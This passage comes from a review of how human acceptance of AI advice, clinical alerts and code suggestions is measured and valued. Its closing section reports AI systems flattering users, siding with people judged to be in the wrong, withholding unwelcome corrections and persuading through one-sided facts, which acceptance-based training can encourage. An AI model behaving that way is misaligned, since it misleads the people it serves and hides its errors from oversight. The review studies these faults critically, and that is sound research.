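| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Participants who saw only the verdict switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to incorrect advice 28.1% of the time, which suggests that they barely distinguished between the two and were mostly reluctant to switch. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9% rate of resisting incorrect advice as a sign that participants could recognise it. With highlighted words, the switching rates were 38.9% for correct advice and 30.5% for incorrect advice. The increase in switching to correct advice (relative AI reliance) was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and neither group did significantly better than people working alone.

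Other experiments confirm that an explanation can improve one rate and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that only pointed to features of the case. Compared with no explanation, they also made people less likely to resist incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%). The paper cautions against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

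Researchers have not settled on one way to count which acceptances and overrides are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three approaches, which differ in how they classify a person who starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and still ends up with the right answer. Under one approach this is appropriate reliance, under another it is "beneficial under-reliance", and Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. Results can therefore differ between studies solely because the definitions differ.

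### Separating how much people rely on advice from how well they choose

Experiments often find that people with AI advice do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet in some of the same experiments, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which researchers usually call overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this contradiction arises because the usual definition doesn't separate following the AI too often or too rarely overall from following it in the wrong cases.

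Their measure compares a real person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right. The calculation uses four scores:

- R₀ is the better of two fixed policies: always following the AI, or always following the person's first answer.
- R is the score of the ideal decision-maker.
- Rₘ is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person.
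- B is the real person's score.

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Dividing by R − R₀ expresses each loss as a share of what the person and the AI could gain by working together.

The woman judging hotel reviews followed the AI in 4 of 10 disagreements. Always following the AI would score 14 out of 20, so R₀ is 14. If the ideal decision-maker could tell who was right in every disagreement, R would be 18. If the ideal decision-maker could follow the AI only four times, it would choose four of the six cases in which the AI was right and score 16. The woman's reliance loss is therefore (18 − 16)/4, or 50%. She scored 14, so her discrimination loss is (16 − 14)/4, also 50%.

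Now suppose that a man with the same first answers follows the AI in 6 disagreements, 4 of them correctly.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Final score out of 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Share of disagreements in which they followed the AI | 40% | 60% |
| Reliance loss | 50% | 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 50% | 100% |

The man follows the AI exactly as often as he should, since it was right in 6 of the 10 disagreements. He needs a better way to spot its mistakes, and encouraging him to trust it either more or less would not help. The woman would gain from following it more often and from choosing better when to follow it.

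Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI of similar ability. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, people who were told the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who were shown highlighted influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss.

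The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat every case as unique, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker always pick the right answer when the person and the AI disagree, so an AI error that nobody could have detected counts against the person. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious benchmark, and reached the same conclusions.

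### What audits of hospital overrides found

Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The ranges for particular types of alert are also wide.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
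| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Overrides of allergy alerts were usually appropriate, so those alerts are a good place to start cutting. Overrides of kidney alerts look more worrying. Poly and colleagues also list an outpatient study, outside the range they give, in which only 12% of kidney-alert overrides were appropriate. Becker's Hospital Review, in *73 of medication related ehr alerts are overridden*, reports that about 60% of all overrides at a large teaching hospital were appropriate, but only 2.2% of those for kidney-related substitutions.

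The type of alert alone doesn't explain these differences. In Boston's intensive care units, reviewers judged 27% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017. Between those periods, the hospital switched from its own record system to a commercial one. Staff had made the old system's alerts as specific as possible. About half of the later overrides were of kidney alerts about electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium, which the old system hadn't produced. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. The share of overrides judged appropriate probably rose because the alerts had become worse.

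By contrast, doctors in the same units overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients in 2016–2017. Reviewers judged 3 of 21 overrides (14.3%) appropriate. If an alert is almost always right, the few overrides will mostly be wrong. Doctors followed nearly all of these alerts, but someone who looked only at the 14.3% might conclude that they were neglecting them.

O'Sullivan and colleagues found similarly wide variation in their meta-analysis of drug-interaction alerts. They also report that the commonly selected reason "will monitor" gave little insight into alert fatigue, and that only 5 of the 44 studies they included assessed clinical outcomes.

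Many of the audits examined only overrides, so they can't show how often clinicians accepted correct alerts. In the Boston units, doctors overrode 88.5% of alerts, and reviewers judged 81.6% of the sampled overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, then for every 1,000 alerts doctors accepted 115 and overrode 885, about 163 of them wrongly. Even if all 115 accepted alerts were correct, doctors accepted only 41% of the 278 correct alerts, and the figure would be lower if some of the accepted alerts were wrong. Reviewers can therefore judge four out of five overrides appropriate even when doctors override most of the correct alerts.

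A recent study of allergy alerts raises the same concern. Masud and colleagues examined 101,492 alerts from the Alabama hospital in 2023, and doctors overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely. An earlier dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug, but it makes a dangerous allergy less likely.

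The doctors overrode alerts at almost the same rate whether or not the patient had a record of receiving the drug before (98.9% with a record, 98.8% without). They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Most of the overrides may well have been right, but doctors who dismissed every alert out of habit would have produced nearly the same figures. Masud and colleagues acknowledge this explanation, which they call "automatism". A reviewer can't tell from one justified override whether the doctor thought about it or was lucky. Comparing responses to correct and incorrect alerts can at least show whether doctors as a group distinguish between them.

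### Judges and child-welfare screeners

Two studies outside medicine reach different conclusions about how well people override algorithms. The first concerns American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often after seeing a recommendation based on an algorithm's risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges who overrode the recommendation made better decisions than the algorithm would have.

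The economists had to deal with missing outcomes, because a court learns whether a released defendant commits pretrial misconduct but never learns what a detained defendant would have done. The courts they studied assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The economists used the differences between judges to estimate how the algorithm would have performed in place of each one. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

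The second study looked at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate with help from a tool that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Although nobody had told staff which scores were wrong, they were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

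The results are compatible because the studies define an error differently. The hotline study counted a score as wrong if the tool had malfunctioned, and staff could notice when a score didn't fit the family's history or the caller's account. The bail study tested whether judges could improve on an algorithm that was working as designed, which is much harder. That algorithm's errors mostly involve people who did what it had rated unlikely, and there may be nothing in their files to identify them. People may therefore help catch faulty data and still make decisions worse when they override a sound prediction. The hotline study didn't establish that each override was best for the child, since a family with a wrongly low score might still not have needed an investigation.

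In both settings the override rate would have been a poor guide. A court that banned all overrides because most judges use them badly would also stop the judges who use them well, and a child-welfare agency that required strict compliance would have acted on more of the faulty scores.

### Hindsight, disagreement and cost

Judging each response requires reliable reviewers. Reviewers who know that a patient came to harm may conclude that the doctor should have foreseen it, even if the override was sensible given what the doctor knew. Guo and colleagues' approach avoids part of this problem in principle, because their ideal decision-maker chooses by the probability that each answer is right. Someone who follows advice with a 90% chance of being right has chosen well even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

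Chart reviewers can guard against bias by fixing their criteria in advance and hiding information from each other. In the Boston study, the people who decided whether a drug had harmed a patient didn't know whether the pharmacists had judged the override appropriate. To prevent hindsight bias, researchers also need to hide the patient's later course from whoever judges the override. Ideally, reviewers also shouldn't know how the doctor responded when they judge the alert. Park and colleagues counted an alert as relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and had helped the physician with the prescription. With that definition, an alert could look less correct because the physician had ignored it.

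Reviewers also disagree with one another, and having at least two judge each case shows how much. Poly and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, much higher than those in Seoul, but only 11 of the 23 studies in their table gave one. A high kappa shows that reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be too strict or too lenient. Two of the studies examined drug-interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011. Reviewers judged 68.2% of overrides appropriate in one and 12% in the other, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.89 respectively. Different alerts or patients may explain some of the gap, but reviewers who agree with their own colleagues could still disagree with another team. Publishing the criteria and having outsiders apply them to some of the same charts would help show which explanation is right.

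The work of review is easier to limit, because a hospital doesn't need to examine every alert. If about 80% of overrides are appropriate, a random sample of roughly 250 overrides is enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The sample size is almost the same for 10,000 overrides as for a million. Estimating how often doctors accept correct alerts takes more work when correct alerts are rare. At the Seoul sample's precision of 7.3%, reviewers would find only about 18 correct alerts in 250.

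Researchers can find more correct alerts by sampling the types most likely to be right, then weighting the results to reflect how common each type is. Automatic checks can also narrow the search. Masud and colleagues used records of the drugs given to patients to look for earlier doses in all 101,492 cases, which would have been impractical by reading charts. Reviewers could then read a sample of those charts to see how often an earlier dose meant that the alert was wrong. Researchers need to sample accepted alerts as well as overrides, because an audit of overrides misses cases where a doctor accepts an alert and wrongly cancels a needed drug.

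## The view that an intervention should be judged by its expected benefit and cost

In decision theory, a system should intervene when the expected benefit is greater than the cost of interrupting, and otherwise stay silent. For a medical alert, the benefit depends on how serious the harm it warns about is, and the cost includes the time doctors spend reading it. Marking each override right or wrong leaves out both. A doctor who ignores a correct warning about a mild rash gets the same mark as one who ignores a correct warning about a fatal reaction. Acceptance and correctness still matter, but only because they help determine how much good an intervention does.

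### Horvitz's rule for interrupting

The idea goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and opened the calendar if a message seemed to propose a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help. Let g be the gain from opening the calendar for someone who wants it, and c the cost of opening it for someone who doesn't. Acting beats waiting if p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means that the program should act only if

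p > c / (c + g)

With a gain of 6 and a cost of 4, the threshold is 40%. If the user is concentrating on something else, the cost of an unwanted calendar might be 14 instead of 4, which would raise the threshold to 70%. If the user is in a hurry, going without help is worse, so the threshold falls.

Horvitz added a third option, asking the user. A question annoys people less than an unwanted calendar, but it is a little less useful than opening the calendar immediately when they want it. Suppose that asking brings a gain of 5 if the user wants the calendar and a loss of 1 if not. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below about 17%, ask if it is between 17% and 75%, and open the calendar without asking if it is above 75%.

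*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) applies the same reasoning to email notifications. Most people eventually check their email without an alert, so the paper counts an alert's value as the loss it prevents by getting them to read the message sooner. Suppose a message loses 2 points of value per minute and the user would otherwise have read it in 30 minutes. An immediate alert is then worth 60 points. That justifies interrupting someone who is browsing, if the interruption does 20 points of harm, but not someone who is giving a presentation, if it does 100. If the user would have looked in five minutes, the alert is worth only 10 points and should wait in both cases. An acceptance rate can't show this difference, because it counts opening the message straight after the alert as an acceptance however soon the user would have opened it unprompted.

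Designers of proactive assistants, which offer help without being asked, still use this rule. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines its assistant's objective as the usefulness of its help minus a weighted cost of intruding, summed over time. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, and compares intervening with "the option value of silence". Silence has option value because the agent can still speak later, when it knows more or the person is less busy.

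### When to show a code suggestion

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out the rule for GitHub Copilot, which proposes code in grey text when a programmer pauses. They measured benefit and cost in the programmer's time. Four times matter:

- V is the time spent reading and checking the suggestion.
- L is the time spent waiting for it to appear (latency).
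- E is the time spent editing the suggestion after accepting it.
- W is the time spent writing the code by hand after rejecting it.

If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion takes V + L + p × E + (1 − p) × W on average. Without the suggestion, the programmer writes the code by hand. Assuming that this also takes W, the time saved by showing the suggestion is

W − [V + L + p × E + (1 − p) × W] = p × (W − E) − V − L

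The saving is positive only if

p > (V + L) / (W − E)

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, there is no wait, writing takes 25 seconds and editing takes 5. The threshold is the 5 seconds of checking divided by the 20 seconds saved by editing instead of writing, or 25%. A simplified version of Cursor's training reward leads to the same threshold, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. It gives +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing.

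The derivation depends on three assumptions. The first is that programmers either accept or reject each suggestion, which is nearly true, since they browsed through alternatives for fewer than 1% of suggestions. The second is that editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code after a rejection. The third is that a rejected suggestion affects the programmer only through the time spent on it. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because a programmer may reject a suggestion and still take an idea from it. If the idea cuts the writing time from 25 seconds to 22, the threshold falls from 25% to about 12%. If the suggestion instead breaks the programmer's concentration and adds 3 seconds, the threshold rises to about 35%.

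The rule also explains why some suggestions are never worth showing. Mozannar and colleagues found that the suggestions their model rated most likely to be rejected included single characters, such as a bracket, and the ends of words programmers were already typing. They suspected that programmers didn't notice the single characters, and that the distraction of the word endings outweighed the keystrokes saved. If a suggestion takes a second to check and saves half a second of typing, the threshold is 200%, so even certain acceptance wouldn't justify showing it.

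Correctness affects this calculation only through editing time. If programmers often accept faulty code and have to repair it, the average editing time might rise from 5 seconds to 15, and the threshold would double to 50%. But a bug that nobody notices until the product ships adds nothing to the editing time, so a programmer who quickly accepts the faulty code appears to have saved 15 seconds.

*PRISM* (2026), a method for proactive assistants, estimates the probability that the person needs help separately from the probability that they would accept it. It intervenes if

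P(accept) ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + P(need) × cost of missed help)

If missed help counts four times as much as a false alarm, the assistant needs at least a 25% chance of acceptance to make an offer when the probability of need is 75%, and at least a 50% chance when the probability of need is 25%. However, the rule counts any offer the person wouldn't accept as a false alarm, even a correct warning. It doesn't penalize an unnecessary or harmful offer that the person accepts.

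### Combining correctness and acceptance

OpenAI's formula for its code reviewer has the opposite gap. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that is 80% likely to be correct then saves an average of 24 − 5 − 2 = 17 minutes, and any comment with more than a 37.5% chance of being correct is worth making. If catching a bug would save ten hours, a 2.5% chance is enough. For a matter of style that saves 2 minutes, even a comment that is certain to be correct loses 3 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues' example of such a minor issue is a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. The formula therefore sets a different standard for each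 kind of bug, unlike Google's flat 10% limit on effective false positives.

But the formula has no term for whether the person acts. A correct comment that the developer ignores saves nothing, yet it scores the same as one that leads to a fix. OpenAI's engineers could account for this by including ignored comments in the average for "cost saved", but then a fall in the figure could mean either that the bugs had become less serious or that developers had stopped responding.

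The missing term is easy to add. The following version is an illustration, not a formula from OpenAI or Mozannar and colleagues:

value = P(correct) × acceptance when correct × benefit − P(incorrect) × acceptance when incorrect × harm − attention cost

Benefit is what the person gains by accepting a correct intervention, and harm is what they lose by accepting an incorrect one. Attention cost is the time they spend reading and checking an intervention, whether or not they accept it.

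The formula shows when a higher acceptance rate is good. Suppose a system makes 1,000 interventions, 10% of them correct, and accepting a correct one brings a benefit of 50. A redesign makes the messages more persuasive, and acceptance rises by 20 percentage points for both correct and incorrect interventions.

| | Harm of 2 | Harm of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 more correct interventions accepted | +1,000 | +1,000 |
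| 180 more incorrect interventions accepted | −360 | −1,800 |
| Change in value | +640 | −800 |

Someone who looked only at acceptance would call the redesign a success in both cases. With a harm of 10, it makes people worse off. In general, raising both acceptance rates equally helps only if

P(correct) × benefit > P(incorrect) × harm

At 10% precision and a benefit of 50, expected benefit and expected harm are equal when the harm is about 5.6. If the harm is lower, raising acceptance also increases value, even when acceptance of correct and incorrect interventions rises equally. If the harm is higher, raising acceptance reduces value unless acceptance of correct interventions rises sufficiently more than acceptance of incorrect ones. With a harm of 10, it would have to rise at least 1.8 times as much.

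Better precision can also remove the conflict. With a benefit of 50 and a harm of 10, accepting every intervention becomes worthwhile once precision passes about 17%. The engineers who judge tools by acceptance mostly work on systems with high precision, and many of their tools' wrong suggestions do little damage because someone tests or reviews the code afterwards. Hospital alerts often have low precision, and a doctor who wrongly cancels a drug can hurt a patient. This may partly explain why the two fields use different measures.

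Those measures correspond to particular values of benefit and harm. Google's effective false-positive rate essentially treats the formula's harm term as a benefit. The rate of appropriate responses, which Ray and colleagues recommend for hospitals, sets harm equal to benefit because it weights both kinds of right response equally. Neither measure includes attention cost.

The two imaginary hospitals have the same override rate, but the formula gives them very different scores. With a benefit of 50, a harm of 10 and an attention cost of 1 per alert, the first hospital gains 2,800 points from its 1,000 alerts and the second loses 1,400. Having no alerts would score zero, so the second hospital would do better to switch its alerts off until it had fixed them.

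Lower acceptance can also make an intervention more valuable. In Tao and colleagues' classroom experiment, students who had to write reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones, which is a benefit if accepting a flawed suggestion does any harm. Writing reasons also took effort, so whether the requirement was worthwhile depends on how much a better proposal matters compared with the time spent.

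### Advice that people follow only some of the time

The acceptance rate affects whether a system should speak, and it can also change what the system should recommend. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies a person who follows an algorithm's recommendation some of the time and otherwise does what they usually do. The adherence level is the share of the time that they follow the recommendation.

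Their main example has two steps, which they suggest imagining as a doctor's choice of treatment and then of follow-up. The algorithm recommends a new treatment that the doctor isn't used to prescribing, and then the right follow-up. The doctor usually prescribes the old treatment, and the doctor's usual follow-up is harmful after the new treatment. Their illustrative numbers give three possible results.

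| What the doctor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Old treatment | 0.50 |
| New treatment, recommended follow-up | 0.55 |
| New treatment, usual follow-up | −0.45 |

A doctor who always follows the advice gets 0.55. A doctor who follows each recommendation half the time gets 0.50 in half the cases, 0.55 in a quarter and −0.45 in a quarter. The average is 0.275, well below the 0.50 the doctor would get with no advice. Even at 90% adherence the average is 0.455, and the new treatment is worth recommending only if adherence is above 95%. Below that, the algorithm should recommend the old treatment, although the new one is better when a doctor uses it properly.

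Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also simulated larger problems. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine, and an algorithm that didn't account for the operator sometimes not following its advice lost up to 13.34% of the best achievable return. In a simplified medical problem, the loss reached 6.52% if doctors habitually gave low doses, but was close to zero if they habitually gave high ones. The loss therefore depends heavily on what people do when they don't follow the advice.

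This result doesn't apply to every intervention. If decisions don't affect one another, as when a doctor treats unrelated patients, and people are equally likely to follow any recommendation, partial adherence reduces the value of the advice but doesn't change which advice is best. Many code comments and prescribing alerts are close to this case.

The best advice can change even for a single decision if people are more likely to follow some recommendations than others. Suppose the ideal dose change would bring a benefit of 10 but doctors would make it only 20% of the time, while a smaller change would bring 6 and doctors would make it 60% of the time. Recommending the smaller change has an expected benefit of 3.6, compared with 2 for the ideal one. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, did something similar in its warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. Grand-Clément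 and Pauphilet report that researchers changed the recommendations for orders where workers had more than a 50% chance of overruling them. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The fall in packing time matters more, because the company could have improved adherence alone by recommending whatever box workers would have picked anyway.

An algorithm that makes such adjustments needs an estimate of adherence, which is hard to get when the recommendation matches what the person would have done anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that a cautious designer needs only the lowest plausible value, because the advice that is best at that level also has the best worst-case result across the plausible range.

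A larger limitation for anyone interested in appropriate overrides is that their model assumes the algorithm knows the problem fully and people depart from its advice without regard to whether the advice is right. Under these assumptions, overrides can never improve on the best possible advice. In Seoul, by contrast, physicians overrode incorrect alerts far more often than correct ones. A model of such alerts would need separate adherence levels for correct and incorrect advice, as in the combined formula.

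In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let the adviser stay silent and gave it a fixed penalty for each piece of advice. The adviser then speaks only if advising now, and as well as possible afterwards, is better than leaving the person alone from then on by at least that penalty. A higher penalty makes the adviser speak less often, and users could choose the level they prefer. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no need to advise an expert who already does nearly as well as possible, or someone who performs badly but rarely follows advice.

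That second case is troubling in practice, because the people who ignore a system may be the ones who most need its help. If a doctor follows 2% of correct warnings, and following one brings a benefit of 50 points, then a warning that is certain to be correct is worth 1 point on average. The rule would withhold that warning if it took up 2 points' worth of the doctor's attention. The rule would still allow a warning about a fatal overdose if the benefit were large enough. But it treats the 2% as fixed, when a clearer message or fewer false alarms might raise it.

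### Why the most accurate AI may not make the best team

Engineers can also account for people's responses when they train the AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, considered a person who sees an AI's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the problem alone. A correct final decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and solving the problem alone subtracts half a point for effort. A person who is always right when working alone should accept only recommendations with at least 75% confidence. The AI's accuracy on less confident recommendations is irrelevant, because the person will ignore them.

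A small example shows how a less accurate model can then be more useful. Suppose that two models each handle 100 cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with full confidence, all correct | 40 | 60 |
| Remaining cases | 60, of which 42 correct | 40, of which 20 correct |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 82% | 80% |
| Cases the person solves | 60 | 40 |
| Team score | 70 | 80 |

Model A gets more answers right, but its extra correct answers are in cases where the person doesn't rely on it. With Model B, the person has to solve 20 fewer cases than with Model A.

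Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected score instead of the model's own accuracy. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, a simple model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while the team's actual score rose from 0.593 to 0.654 per case. They also trained two types of model on each of four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The team's actual score fell in all eight comparisons, even though its expected score, calculated from the model's confidence, usually rose. On the hospital data, the team's actual score with the simple model fell from 0.80 to 0.765.

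The training method caused some of the problem. When the researchers simplified the datasets and searched exhaustively for the model with the best actual score, they found slight improvements on two of the four real datasets. The paper shows that the most accurate model does not always make the best team, but it does not show that engineers can reliably train a model that makes a better one. The users were also simulated. They trusted the AI's stated confidence completely and always made the choice with the higher expected score. Bansal and colleagues warn that this policy could be dangerous in real settings, because people would stop checking confident recommendations.

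### The difficulty of estimating benefit and cost

All these rules need numbers that a system rarely has. To apply their own threshold, Mozannar and colleagues had to predict how long a programmer would take to check a suggestion, edit it or write the code by hand. They had records from 535 programmers, covering 168,807 suggestions, and started with checking time, which they expected to be the easiest to predict. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time (R² = 0.13), which was not much better than guessing the median every time.

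They therefore used the only quantity they could estimate well enough, the probability of acceptance, to build a filter that hides the suggestions programmers are most likely to reject. The original rule justifies this filter if its cut-off is low. For example, if the true threshold is never below 10%, hiding suggestions with less than a 10% chance of acceptance will never hide one that would have saved time. But a filter this cautious still shows many unhelpful suggestions.

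With a higher cut-off, the filter can hide the wrong suggestions. Suppose two suggestions each have a 20% chance of acceptance. One is a long function that takes 10 seconds to check, 100 to write and 20 to edit, so its threshold is 12.5% and it is worth showing. The other is a short line that takes 3 seconds to check, 8 to write and 1 to edit, so its threshold is about 43% and it is not worth showing. A filter based on acceptance alone must treat them the same. In practice, a method that starts from expected benefit can therefore come close to judging suggestions by acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues recognise this danger and note that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful.

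Even acceptance depends on things the software can't detect. In an earlier study by the same group, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared, choosing from twelve states. Adding these labels raised a model's accuracy at predicting whether a programmer would accept a suggestion from 61.9% to 83.6%. A suggestion that helps someone who is waiting for one may only distract someone who is thinking through a design, even if the code on the screen is identical.

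The improvement may be smaller in a real product. The programmers labeled their state of mind afterwards, and knowing whether they had accepted a suggestion could have influenced what they remembered. A working system would also have to infer the user's state of mind from indirect signs. Horvitz and colleagues proposed using calendars, keyboard and mouse activity, and the sound in a user's office, but many people would object to an assistant that listened to their office to decide when to interrupt.

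Even with better sensors, someone would still have to decide how much each outcome is worth. LookOut let users set these values, which is reasonable when only their own time is at stake. In a hospital, warnings take up the doctor's attention while the patient receives most of the benefit, so a doctor who set the threshold to suit their own workload could silence warnings that the patient would want them to see.

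## The view that acceptance should not be a training target

The three views described so far all give designers some reason to want more acceptance, at least of correct interventions. Critics of one common way of training chat assistants argue that nobody should reward a system for getting it. Their argument has three steps:

1. People more readily accept things that are easy, pleasant or already in line with what they believe.
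2. A system rewarded for acceptance therefore learns to offer more of those things.
3. The system then softens or withholds correct interventions that people don't want to hear.

Suppose a writing assistant correctly points out all 100 mistakes in people's drafts. Sixty are typing errors, and people correct 80% of those. The other forty are flaws in the main argument, and people correct only 20% of those. The acceptance rate is 56%. If the assistant stops mentioning flaws in the argument, the acceptance rate rises to 80% and precision stays at 100%. But recall falls from 100% to 60%, and eight serious flaws that people would have fixed stay in their drafts. The simplified version of Cursor's training reward described earlier would teach the assistant to do this, because it discourages any suggestion with less than a 25% chance of acceptance.

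### Flattery, silence and persuasion

Training on acceptance can produce three different faults.

| Fault | What the system does | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Praises people or agrees with them when they are wrong | Precision falls |
| Silence | Withholds a correct intervention, or makes it too vague to act on | Recall falls, while precision may not change |
| Persuasion | Uses pressure or misleading reasons to get agreement | People accept more incorrect interventions as well as more correct ones |

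Fact-checkers who read everything an assistant writes can find false praise, but they can't find a warning it never gave. Persuasion can also pass a fact-check, for example if the assistant mentions only the true facts that favour its suggestion.

Companies that run chat assistants rarely know whether people acted on a correction, so they rely on signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up. Approval is an unreliable sign of acceptance, because people can follow advice they dislike or ignore advice they enjoyed.

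### Whether people prefer an AI that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

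The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. People whose actions were endorsed rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

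Nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some people may have deserved the endorsement. The other two experiments avoided this problem by asking people to imagine themselves in disputes where the Reddit forum had judged the poster wrong, and the results were similar. But all three experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so they can't show whether agreement attracted people or criticism put them off.

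Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one, which questioned the person's views. When 500 people tried all three without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

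Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people used one of the three chatbots or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, which the researchers had designed around possibly unwise actions, such as neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, but felt no more certain of their views than people with the neutral chatbot. Intention to act is closer to acceptance than a quality rating is. The result for certainty suggests that some of the difference in conviction that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from disapproval lowering people's confidence.

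Ratings from ordinary use show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. The classifier flagged interactions that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming their belief that others were persecuting them. Users gave flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average.

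A few conversations showed signs that the distortion had actually happened. Approval was well below average where people had acted on the assistant's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many of them expressed regret. It was above average where people had adopted a false belief. Approval therefore seems to fall mainly when the person notices the harm. The severe forms occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million. The ratings don't show how the same users would have responded to a more careful answer.

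### How people receive refusals and criticism

People also give low ratings to an AI that declines to answer, even when the alternative is a wrong answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people evaluate 18 responses each. Some responses were true and some false, and most groups also saw refusals. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. They rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

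The researchers had chosen the questions, so a wrong answer cost participants nothing. Someone with a medical decision to make might prefer the refusal.

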